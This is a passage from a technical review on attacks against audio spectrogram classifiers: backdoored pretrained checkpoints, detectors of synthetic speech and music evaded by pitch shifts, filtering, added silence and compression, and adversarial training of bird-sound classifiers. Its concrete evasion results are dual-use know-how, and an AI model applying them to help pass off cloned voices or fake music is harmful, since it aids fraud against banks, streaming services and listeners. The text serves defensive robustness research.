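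These results don't show whether a backdoor in an ImageNet checkpoint would survive fine-tuning on spectrograms. If the backbone is frozen, the altered weights don't change, so the trigger still affects the features. Full fine-tuning could weaken that effect, especially in deeper layers. Palanisamy and colleagues' DenseNet kept its accuracy without its fourth block, so a developer could remove that block, along with any part of a backdoor that depends on it. A backdoor in the early layers would be more likely to remain.

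The trigger would also have to work as a sound. A small bright square in a spectrogram corresponds roughly to a short burst of noise in a narrow frequency band, which someone could add to a recording. A trigger that depends on red-green contrast could never appear if the front end copies one spectrogram into all three channels. A publisher planting a latent backdoor for sirens would probably need siren recordings and a good guess at the developer's front end to tie the trigger to the right features.

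A developer can compare the downloaded file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one on the original publisher's site. This detects a file that someone altered after its release, but not a backdoor that the publisher included.

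## Detectors of synthetic speech and music under attack

People who pass synthetic audio off as real have a motive to fool spectrogram classifiers. Sunday mentions a music producer who faced felony charges over more than $10 million in streaming royalties. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by the streaming service Deezer that up to 85% of its AI-music streams were fraudulent. A criminal can also use a cloned voice to pass a bank's voice check.

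A detector can accept a fake as real or flag a real recording as fake. A fraudster usually wants the first error, but Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeePen* that false alarms are also useful to an attacker, because enough of them make people stop trusting the detector. An attacker can cause both errors with free audio software and no knowledge of the detector.

### What ordinary edits do to the spectrogram

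Added noise mostly changes the quiet cells of a log spectrogram, so it can hide faint traces of synthesis. Background music also covers quiet regions, but less evenly, and it adds notes and beats. A low-pass filter empties the rows above its cutoff frequency, and a high-pass filter empties those below. Equalisation raises or lowers whole bands by a roughly fixed number of decibels. Formats such as MP3 discard sound that listeners are unlikely to notice, which leaves gaps in the faint regions and, at low bitrates, often empties the top rows.

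A tempo change stretches or squeezes the spectrogram along the time axis but leaves each frequency in its row. A pitch shift moves the frequencies and keeps the duration. Dugelay and colleagues explain that software usually shifts pitch in two steps. First, a phase vocoder changes the duration by rebuilding the sound from its STFT with the slices spaced differently. Resampling then restores the original duration and moves every frequency. A speed change uses only resampling, so it alters both pitch and duration, like a record played too fast.

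### Why a pitch shift is not like moving an object

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. An object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears, but height in a spectrogram is frequency, so moving a pattern up or down makes it a different sound. The exact frequency of a pattern can also be evidence that a song is synthetic. Many music generators use transposed convolutions, layers that expand a compressed code into a waveform. These layers leave peaks of energy at frequencies that depend on the generator's architecture and not on its training data. A pitch shift moves those peaks, so a detector that has learned where to find them may miss them.

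The pattern also changes shape, because a shift of n semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(n/12), or about 1.12 for two semitones up. At that setting, a component at 1 kHz rises by 122 Hz and one at 8 kHz by 980 Hz. With the mel bands of Perch 2.0, a component at 200 Hz moves by about one band and one at 8 kHz by more than four. The overtones of a note therefore spread apart as they rise, whereas an object that moves across a photograph can keep its shape. The background sound shifts too, and anything near the top of the spectrogram may move out of it.

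Changing the playback speed multiplies every frequency f by the same factor α. Only a logarithmic frequency axis turns this into a shift of equal size at every frequency, because log(αf) = log f + log α. Dugelay and colleagues used this property in a small detector with no pretrained backbone. It averages the spectrogram over time, isolates the peaks and slides one learned pattern along the logarithmic axis to find the best match. They tested it on songs from the commercial generator Suno v5, played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. After training on unedited songs only, it had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.986, compared with 0.745 for a similar detector with a linear axis.

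Pitch-shifted fakes were harder to detect, even for a version trained on speed changes. That version still scored most of them higher than real songs (AUC 0.963), but its F1 score was only 0.279 because many of those scores fell below the threshold for calling a song synthetic. The vocoder step weakens the peaks without moving them, and the logarithmic axis can't compensate for that.

### Small edits, large failures in music detection

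Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, passed 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of the encoders and decoders that music generators use. The resulting fakes had the same musical content as the originals, so a network could tell the two apart only by traces of the processing. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on STFT magnitudes and mention no pretraining. They then edited the audio in ways not used in training. The table shows their results, averaged over the nine kinds of fake.

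| Edit to the sound | Fakes detected | Real tracks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Reverberation | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Tempo, 80 to 120% | 77.8% | 99.4% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 48.5% | 99.3% |
| Pitch, up to 2 semitones | 33.7% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 33.2% | 99.9% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 30.2% | 99.5% |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 17.3% | 99.7% |

The average for pitch shifts combines very different results. The network detected only 1 to 3% of the shifted fakes made with two neural codecs, Encodec and DAC, but at least 96% of those made by other methods. Afchar and colleagues infer that it detects traces learned in training and labels music real when it finds none. If so, a fraudster only has to hide those traces and doesn't need to imitate real music.

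### An ImageNet network trained on edited songs

Sunday applied similar pitch and tempo edits to both the human and synthetic clips used to fine-tune the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 described earlier. One copy of the collection had random pitch shifts of up to two semitones up or down, another had random tempo changes between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original, and a third had both. A separate network trained for 20 passes on each of these copies and on the unedited clips, and a fifth trained on all four versions in turn.

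| Training clips | Accuracy | Human clips recognised | Fakes accepted as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.5% | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Tempo changed | 85.4% | 81.0% | 10.5% |
| Pitch shifted | 86.8% | 81.0% | 7.8% |
| Both edits | 84.4% | 79.9% | 10.5% |
| All four versions in turn | 83.5% | 88.9% | 21.7% |

Sunday concludes that such evasion is not insurmountable. The network can learn to classify edited songs almost as well as unedited ones. But Sunday apparently tested each of the first four models only on the kind of clip it was trained on. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many edited fakes would get past the network trained on unedited clips, or how much training on edited clips would reduce that number.

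Most of the differences are also small. With about 537 fakes in each test, 7.8% is 42 fakes and 10.5% is 56, a gap that could easily be chance. The fifth model's result is too large to dismiss as chance. It recognised the most human songs but accepted more than twice as many fakes as any other model, which is a bad trade for a service trying to keep fakes out. Moving the decision threshold might recover some of the loss. Afchar and colleagues report that fine-tuning their own network on the edits reliably restored high accuracy, but they warn that fraudsters will always find an edit the developer didn't include.

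Unlike Sunday's experiment, the benchmark *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on unedited music and then tested them on edited synthetic songs. It combined a pitch shift of one or two semitones with a 10% change of speed. It also added noise, compressed the songs as 128 kbps MP3 files, and ran PGD on the waveform using two waveform detectors, M5 and RawNet2. The table gives the percentage of fakes that each detector missed. The last column covers a separate test on human music uploaded before 2010, from a collection the detectors had not trained on.

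| Detector | Input | Unedited | Pitch and speed | Noise | MP3 | PGD | Unfamiliar human music accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | Waveform | 1.4 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 92.4 | 75.8% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 88.1 | 39.6% |
| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 28.4% |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 0.2 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 0.3 | 19.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 40.7% |
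| AST | Spectrogram | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 9.2 | 79.8% |

Only AST, the spectrogram transformer, is described as starting from ImageNet weights. Liu and colleagues don't say which weights their ResNet18 or ConvNeXt started from, so their ResNet18 may not match Sunday's.

These detectors missed far fewer edited fakes than Afchar and colleagues' network did, but this may be because they tend to call anything unfamiliar synthetic. The ResNet18 labelled 72% of unfamiliar human songs as synthetic (last column). A detector with that tendency would catch many edited fakes without recognising any trace of a generator. It would probably also flag many edited human songs, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Because honest musicians and listeners make the same edits, *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) treats edited audio as a hard negative,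 an example that resembles the target class but doesn't belong to it.

The PGD results don't fairly compare waveform detectors with spectrogram detectors, because the researchers computed the attack on the two waveform models and transferred it to the others. About a tenth of the fakes got past those other detectors. Random noise caused fewer misses in every spectrogram detector, even though its amplitude was at least five times larger, if the paper gives both sizes on the same scale. The attack's loudness alone therefore doesn't explain the misses.

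### Speech detectors often fail in the other direction

Müller and colleagues tested 17 edits to the sound itself on six open detectors of synthetic speech, using no information about the detectors. Two of the six build on networks pretrained on speech, and the researchers describe none as pretrained on images. The table shows results for three detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. Each cell gives the percentage of real recordings recognised as real, then the percentage of fakes detected.

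| Edit | LCNN (cepstral input) | RawNet2 (waveform) | W2V2 (waveform, speech-pretrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 85 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 99 |
| Tempo change | 94 / 85 | 14 / 98 | 3 / 99 |
| Pitch, up to 5 semitones | 81 / 85 | 19 / 99 | 10 / 100 |
| Background music | 39 / 88 | 64 / 78 | 64 / 98 |
| High-pass filter, 2 to 4 kHz | 95 / 20 | 99 / 18 | 86 / 97 |
| Silence added at the start | 11 / 100 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 74 |

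Pitch and tempo edits made the two waveform detectors classify most real speech as fake, the opposite of their effect on Afchar and colleagues' music detector. The traces left by a phase vocoder may resemble those of a speech synthesiser. The cepstral detector was much less sensitive to both edits. But another detector, which combines MFCCs with features from the Whisper speech recogniser, correctly classified only 3% of real recordings after a tempo change, so a spectrogram-based input does not guarantee stability.

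High-pass filtering and added silence are more useful to a forger. On MLAAD, a newer multilingual collection, adding silence at the start of recordings reduced W2V2's detection of fakes from 87% to 17%. In some earlier collections, the length of the silent parts indicated whether a recording was fake, so detectors may have learned to rely on it. High-pass filtering also reduced detection by three commercial services on MLAAD, from 94% to 13%, 99% to 81% and 100% to 48%. The filter makes a voice sound thin, but Müller and colleagues note that poor quality can support a forger's claim that the recording came from a hidden microphone or an intercepted call.

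Retraining W2V2 on all 17 edits raised its average accuracy on ASVspoof from 82.0% to 94.9%. Its accuracy on high-pass-filtered audio rose from 50.8% to 85.7%. Retraining on only nine of the edits gave nearly the same average, 94.6%, so a developer doesn't need training data for every edit.

Training on pitch shifts alone raised accuracy against tempo changes by 29.1 points, and training on tempo changes raised accuracy against pitch shifts by 24.1 points. Müller and colleagues attribute this to tempo changes also altering pitch, but the function they used, from the audio library librosa, is designed to preserve pitch. A likelier explanation is that both edits use the same kind of phase vocoder and the detector learned to ignore its traces.

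### Does a spectrogram input help?

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) has the broadest comparison of waveform and spectrogram detectors. It covers six of each, all trained on the same three speech collections and tested on five. The researchers used four "statistical" edits, which need no gradients, and four gradient attacks, each at several strengths. The table gives the average AUC.

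| Attack | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Added noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer bits per sample | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate fakes more genuine than real speech. If the results are taken at face value, the spectrogram detectors were better on unaltered speech and under PGD, but worse under the ordinary edits and the two attacks that search for the smallest change.

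The comparison doesn't isolate the input type, because no design appears in both groups. The spectrogram group includes an EfficientNet, a capsule network, a constant-Q network and three designs first built to detect forged faces. Uddin and colleagues don't give starting weights for any of them, so the benchmark can't be used as evidence about ImageNet pretraining. EfficientNet is the most likely to have started from ImageNet weights, since its public versions usually come with them.

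The paper also doesn't make clear whether the gradient attacks changed the audio or the spectrograms. Its formulas alter the audio, but it doesn't explain whether the gradients for the spectrogram detectors passed back through the front end that computes the spectrograms. If the attacks altered the spectrograms directly, the two groups of detectors were not tested under the same conditions.

Some of the spectrogram scores can't be right. At an equal error rate of e, the ROC curve passes through a false-alarm rate of e and a detection rate of 1 − e. The curve never falls, so the area under it (AUC) must be at least (1 − e)². For the capsule network under the Carlini–Wagner attack on ASVspoof 2019, the paper reports an equal error rate of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.57, but that error rate requires an AUC of at least 0.62. On another dataset, each of the six spectrogram detectors has exactly the same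 scores under all four gradient attacks. These errors make the spectrogram averages unreliable.

Uddin and colleagues also trained two detectors from each group on attacked examples. After this training, the average AUC reached 0.76 for the two waveform detectors and 0.83 for the two spectrogram detectors. Each average was about 0.05 below the same pair's score on unaltered speech before the training.

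Better-matched comparisons are small. In Subramanian and colleagues' comparison of two DenseNets, described earlier, the waveform version seemed to need a louder perturbation. Afchar and colleagues changed only the input, keeping the training data and general design the same. Accuracy was 95.2% with the waveform and 99.8% with STFT magnitudes, but they tested only the magnitude version on edited sound. It is therefore still unclear how the input type affects security.

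### A transformer that began with ImageNet

*When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested two versions of AST pretrained on ImageNet, one then trained on AudioSet and the other adapted to ASVspoof 2019. The new test set, HSAD, contains human speech, cloned voices, fully synthetic speech and hybrids that splice real and synthetic segments. The researchers degraded some recordings with noise at 10 to 30 dB SNR, a 4 kHz low-pass filter or Opus compression.

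Before training on HSAD, the AudioSet version of AST scored 93.67% but labelled every genuine human recording as fake. A detector that labelled every recording as fake would get the same score if 93.67% of the recordings were fake. The result is also weak evidence about AST, because AudioSet training prepares a network to identify sounds, not to judge whether a voice is real.

Fine-tuning on HSAD brought both versions to 97% accuracy. The AudioSet version's errors on human speech fell from 1,207 to 197, which is still about 16% of the genuine recordings. Three speech-pretrained waveform transformers scored between 96.8% and 97.9% after the same fine-tuning, so these results don't show that either kind of input is better. Hu and colleagues didn't test pitch shifts or gradient attacks, or report separate scores for clean and degraded recordings.

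The results of Liu and colleagues give a more useful comparison of transformers and convolutional networks under attack. AST, a transformer, missed only 4.2% of the fakes with altered pitch and speed, while the convolutional networks ResNet18 and ConvNeXt missed 11.3% and 17.0%. AST might have been expected to be more sensitive to pitch shifts, because it adds a learned code to each patch to mark its position and so has direct information about frequency, whereas a convolutional network gets most of its positional information indirectly, from the edges of the array.

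AST was also the worst of the spectrogram detectors on MP3 files, missing 24.9% of fakes while the two convolutional networks missed less than 1%. Neither result can be attributed to AST's ImageNet pretraining, because AST received spectrograms with 1,000 columns while ConvNeXt received the same ten seconds compressed into 128, and no version of AST in the benchmark started from random weights.

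## What pretraining and adversarial training do for robustness

A developer can start a spectrogram classifier from random weights, from ordinary ImageNet weights, from ImageNet weights trained to resist attacks, or from weights learned on audio. To measure how this choice affects robustness, researchers would need to train the same network design from each starting point in the same way, then attack every copy with the same budget. Nobody seems to have published such a test on spectrograms, even for two of the four starting points. Palanisamy and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with random ones but measured accuracy only on unaltered sound.

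The best evidence on starting weights comes from photographs. The evidence on adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked examples, is more direct, because two research groups have tried it on spectrograms with pretrained image networks. One found that it improved performance on unaltered sound, while the other found that it reduced accuracy considerably.

### Training against an attacker

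Ordinary training searches for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside this one:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each example x, the inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a large network, so developers alternate between them. At each training step, they attack the current network, usually with PGD, and then update the weights using the altered examples. They have to repeat the attack each time because every update changes the network.

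With ten-step PGD, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) puts the training time at ten or more times the usual. Many developers save time by using one-step FGSM instead. But a weak attack can find a loss well below the true maximum, so the network may learn to resist that attack and little else.

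### What photographs show about starting weights

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then adversarially trained it for five passes over CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table compares this network with networks that started from random weights. The attacks took 20 steps and changed each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

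| Starting weights | Training on the new task | CIFAR-10, unaltered / attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 96.0% / 0% | 81.0% / 0% |
| Random | Adversarial | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | Adversarial | 87.1% / 57.4% | 59.2% / 33.5% |

The adversarially trained ImageNet weights raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 and 9.2 points and barely changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pretraining against targeted attacks. The benefit therefore depends on how the public network was trained, not just on its exposure to photographs.

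Hendrycks and colleagues also removed 153 ImageNet categories related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Its accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04 points, so the robustness depended little on having seen similar objects. This is weak evidence that the robustness might carry over to spectrograms, since the remaining images were still photographs.

Robustness can also carry over when most of the network is frozen. When Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained only the final layer on the new task, accuracy under attack was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than for a whole network adversarially trained from random weights. A backbone's vulnerability on ImageNet also correlates strongly with its vulnerability on new tasks after linear probing, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*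 (2025). Under the more damaging of two attacks, MoCoV3, one of the more robust backbones, lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives theoretical support for adversarial pretraining in a much simpler setting. It analyzes simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. A deep enough model can approach the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks of the same family, using only unaltered examples, if its pretraining was adversarial but not if it was ordinary, even with unlimited data. The proof doesn't cover convolutional networks or fine-tuning.

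### Do robust weights cost accuracy?

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks were better starting points for ordinary use on 12 image collections, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. With a frozen backbone, the best robust weights beat the best ordinary weights on all 12, with an average accuracy of 73.6% against 68.5%. More than half of that gain came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With full fine-tuning, the averages were 87.3% for robust weights and 86.6% for ordinary weights.

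For one network design, the robust version scored lower than the ordinary version on ImageNet (56.78% versus 73.66%) but higher on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning (97.27% versus 96.08%).

These accuracies were measured on unaltered pictures, so they don't show how much robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, suggests that some does, since starting from an adversarially trained model cut the success rate of attacks built from the public weights to below 30%. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights could probably do better.

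The best training budget also depended on the task. Salman and colleagues got their best results with an ℓ2 budget (ε) of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, while budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better on the other collections. Their explanation is that a network trained to be insensitive to changes of size ε will also be insensitive to differences between classes that are smaller than ε. CIFAR pictures are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads every detail over many pixels, which makes the differences between classes larger. When they shrank the pictures in all 12 collections to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with ε in much the same way for each collection.

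This is a reason to try several robust checkpoints on spectrograms, especially those trained with small perturbation budgets. Two bird species may differ only in a faint overtone, which a strongly robust network could have learned to ignore. Copying the spectrogram into three channels adds no difficulty, because a network that withstands all separate changes to red, green and blue within a budget also withstands equal changes to all three within that budget.

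### Adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights

Most public ImageNet weights come from ordinary training, but a developer can still fine-tune them adversarially. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) warns that this can work poorly, because a network attacked at full strength from the start is slow to learn the new task. It proposes raising the attack strength ε on a schedule, so that the network can adapt to the task before the strongest attacks begin. The paper leaves open whether slow adaptation is the only cause.

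*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks many combinations of network, starting weights and training loss. After five passes of adversarial fine-tuning, the top three combinations all used medium-sized networks that started from adversarially trained ImageNet weights. The best used a small version of ConvNeXt trained with TRADES, a method explained below.

Robust weights had no clear advantage among large networks. A vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet weights came sixth overall, with a ranking score of 1,502. ConvNeXt-B came seventh with weights learned from image-text pairs (1,499) and eighth with adversarially trained ImageNet weights (1,474). The winner scored 1,987, so the order of these three means little. Developers using ConvNeXt-B, the network in the main bird-sound study, therefore have less reason to insist on robust starting weights.

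Audio pretraining doesn't make a model robust by itself. Nafez and colleagues attacked speech recognisers that had learned from large amounts of speech, and the attacks still made the transcripts unusable. Those results can't show which kind of pretraining is safer, because there was no otherwise identical model pretrained on ImageNet for comparison.

### TRADES with weight perturbation

Heinrich and colleagues ran the most detailed test of adversarial training on spectrograms with a modern image network. They combined two methods. TRADES separates giving the right answer from giving a stable answer. Adversarial weight perturbation makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. The combined objective is

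minimise over θ, maximise over v, the average of L(f_θ₊ᵥ(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f_θ₊ᵥ(x), f_θ₊ᵥ(x + δ))

Here v is a small change to the weights and δ is the attack on the spectrogram. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean spectrogram. The second grows as the network's scores for the clean and altered spectrograms diverge. It doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises a change of answer whether or not the original answer was right. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, which Heinrich and colleagues weighted equally.

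Each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the weights and compute a one-step FGSM attack on each spectrogram, with ε = 0.1.
2. Find the weight change v that most increases the combined loss. Its size in each layer can be at most 0.5% of the size of that layer's weights. This step begins only after the first eight of 20 passes through the data.
3. Compute the gradient of the combined loss with the weights shifted by v.
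4. Remove v and update the original weights with that gradient.

The weight change favours solutions where the loss stays low in all directions around the final weights. Networks in such flat regions tend to keep more of their robustness on new data than networks that fit the training attacks very closely.

Heinrich and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with an asymmetric one. Several birds can sing at once, so the network scores each species separately, and most species are absent from any one clip. Absent species that the network already scores correctly would otherwise dominate training, so the asymmetric loss reduces their influence.

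The two versions of adversarial training use different attacks. In output training, the attack increases the classification loss. In embedding training, it lowers the cosine similarity between the backbone's original and attacked features at each position in an 8 by 19 grid. Both versions keep the same second term, which compares the final scores.

### The bird classifiers

One of the two classifiers was a ConvNeXt-B with an ordinary final layer. The other, AudioProtoPNet, had the same backbone followed by a layer of prototypes, 20 for each species. A prototype is a learned list of features that represents a typical piece of a species' sound. The network finds where in the spectrogram each prototype matches best and bases its scores on these matches, so an expert can see which sounds led to a decision.

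The networks in the adversarial study probably started from ImageNet weights. The appendix doesn't give the starting weights, but it says the shared training set-up follows *AudioProtoPNet* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, in which ConvNeXt-B started from ImageNet weights. Every version apparently had the same starting weights, so the results measure the effect of the training method, not of the starting weights.

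The training recordings came from Xeno-canto, a public collection where each recording usually focuses on one bird. The test recordings came from unattended recorders in seven places, with 21 to 132 species in each set, and contain overlapping songs, wind and other background noise. Heinrich and colleagues used an eighth set, from Powdermill in Pennsylvania, to choose the training budget. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

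The table gives mean average precision across species on unaltered recordings, before and after output training. The last column shows an estimate of how much the test sounds differ from the training sounds, based on the distance between their Perch 2.0 features.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, ordinary → adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary → adversarial | Estimated difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|
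| Amazon Basin | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 10,925 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 9,368 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 8,724 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 7,974 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 7,945 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 7,692 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 7,621 |
| Average | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 | |

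Embedding training helped less, with averages of 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet. The 2024 paper reports an average of 0.42 on the same seven sets for an AudioProtoPNet trained ordinarily on 1.5 million clips of 9,734 species. Adversarial training thus brought a network trained on much narrower collections to the same average, although the 2024 model had far more species to learn.

Adversarial training improved how well the network ranked recordings for the average species, but its effect on top-1 accuracy was less consistent. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the highest-scoring species is actually present. ConvNeXt's average top-1 accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.57, and its accuracy on the High Sierra Nevada set fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

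### Why clean performance can improve

Networks learn any pattern that predicts the label in the training data, including accidental ones. Suppose the notes of one species stand 10 dB above the background, and its recordings happen to have 0.5 dB more microphone hiss than those of other species. An ordinary network can use both clues. In adversarial training with a budget of 0.1, or about 1.3 dB, the attack can turn the 0.5 dB excess of hiss into a 0.8 dB deficit, but it can only reduce the notes to 8.7 dB above the background. The network therefore learns to rely on the notes.

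A network that ignores the hiss would lose some accuracy on clips from the same recordists. It does better on clips from an unattended recorder, where the hiss is the same for every species and so is a useless or misleading clue. Adversarial training can thus lower accuracy on familiar recordings and raise it on unfamiliar ones.

The test results fit this account only loosely. The Amazon Basin set differs most from the training data and gained a lot, but Sapsucker Woods gained as much or more with a much smaller estimated difference. Across the seven sets, the rank correlation between gain and difference was 0.43 for output training and 0.75 for embedding training. Both are below the value of about 0.79 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven points.

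On the Powdermill set, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 after ordinary training, 0.53 after output training with ε = 0.001, and 0.56 with ε = 0.1. The smaller budget is about 0.013 dB, far too small to reverse the hiss clue in the example, yet training with it gave two thirds of the gain. Some other part of the method probably helped, most likely the weight perturbation, whose limit did not depend on ε. Heinrich and colleagues did not test the parts separately.

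### How much attack resistance the training gave

Heinrich and colleagues measured robustness with the score

exp(1 − clean precision / precision under attack)

A network that loses no precision scores 1. The score falls much faster than the share of precision the network keeps. For example, a score of 0.10 means that the network kept about 30% of its clean precision. The table gives the average score, with the approximate share of precision kept in brackets.

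| Attack and ε | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, output training | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 0.001 | 0.83 (84%) | 0.89 (90%) | 0.84 (85%) | 0.88 (89%) |
| Output, 0.01 | 0.02 (20%) | 0.10 (30%) | 0.03 (22%) | 0.15 (35%) |
| Output, 0.05 | <0.01 (<18%) | <0.01 (<18%) | <0.01 (<18%) | <0.01 (<18%) |
| Embedding, 0.01 | 0.60 (66%) | 0.75 (78%) | 0.74 (77%) | 0.89 (90%) |
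| Embedding, 0.05 | 0.03 (22%) | 0.27 (43%) | 0.02 (20%) | 0.56 (63%) |
| Embedding, 0.1 | <0.01 (<18%) | 0.09 (29%) | <0.01 (<18%) | 0.35 (49%) |

Adversarial training helped little against an attacker who can use the whole network. At ε = 0.01, a change of about 0.13 dB per cell, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt still lost roughly 70% of its precision. At ε = 0.05, neither classifier was useful under any training method. Better performance on clean data didn't guarantee robustness. ConvNeXt's clean performance improved most on Sapsucker Woods, but the adversarially trained network's score on that dataset still rounded to zero under the output attack at ε = 0.01.

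The results for embedding attacks are much better, and they are relevant to an attacker who has only a public backbone and can't see the final layer. Heinrich and colleagues computed the attacks on the fine-tuned backbone, which should make them stronger than attacks built from the original public weights. They didn't test attacks built from the public weights, the kind that Nafez and colleagues designed their defence to resist.

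Surprisingly, output training protected against embedding attacks better than embedding training did. At ε = 0.05, embedding training raised ConvNeXt's score to only 0.12, compared with 0.27 for output training. This is probably because both methods penalise changes in the final scores, so the network learns little from an attack that changes the features without changing the scores.

Output training also made AudioProtoPNet's explanations more stable. In one test, the attacker pushed the features of a recording towards a randomly chosen prototype, which could make the network point to the wrong sound as its evidence. At ε = 0.1, Heinrich and colleagues' combined score for the stability of features and classifications was 0.27 after ordinary training and 0.65 after output training.

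### How strong the tests were

All the attacks in the table used ten PGD steps from one random starting point. More steps or starting points could find stronger attacks, so the scores are upper limits on robustness. A longer search might lower AudioProtoPNet's score of 0.56 under embedding attacks, but it would hardly change the results for output attacks at ε = 0.05, which had already succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their image networks with 20 steps and also ran checks with 100 steps and several starting points.

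The training attack may have been too weak. The bird networks trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, on changes of up to 0.1, but failed against PGD at half that size. Hendrycks and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained on ten-step attacks, kept about two thirds of its accuracy against attacks as large as those in its training. Networks trained with FGSM sometimes learn to resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Heinrich and colleagues don't report how the bird networks did against FGSM, so it isn't clear whether this happened. Changes of up to 0.1 may also have been too large for the networks to learn to resist.

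The attacks changed the log-mel spectrogram rather than the sound, so an attack that changes the audio under the same limit on each cell might do less damage. But an attacker who uploads audio has no such limit and can easily change quiet cells by more than the 1.3 dB used in training. The scores therefore don't show how loud a perturbation must be to fool these classifiers, with or without adversarial training.

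### Environmental sounds

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues earlier got a much less favourable result with six pretrained image networks. They also trained with FGSM, using spectrograms from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, and in some versions added tonnetz features, which describe harmony. The table averages their results over the six networks. Its last column shows how much larger a perturbation had to be, on average, to fool the adversarially trained network than to fool the original.

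| Dataset and input | Accuracy before | Drop after adversarial training | Increase in perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, STFT | 67.5% | 10.3 | 1.9 times |
| ESC-50, DWT | 68.9% | 13.6 | 1.8 times |
| ESC-50, STFT and tonnetz | 68.2% | 23.3 | 1.9 times |
| ESC-50, DWT and tonnetz | 68.8% | 20.1 | 2.1 times |
| UrbanSound8K, STFT | 88.0% | 15.6 | 1.8 times |
| UrbanSound8K, DWT | 89.1% | 17.0 | 2.3 times |
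| UrbanSound8K, STFT and tonnetz | 88.4% | 22.3 | 2.0 times |
| UrbanSound8K, DWT and tonnetz | 89.4% | 24.1 | 2.0 times |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in all 48 combinations of network, dataset and input, by 7 to 29 percentage points if that is what the paper means by "percentage drop". But it also meant that an attacker needed a perturbation about twice as large. Adding tonnetz features increased the accuracy loss without consistently improving robustness.

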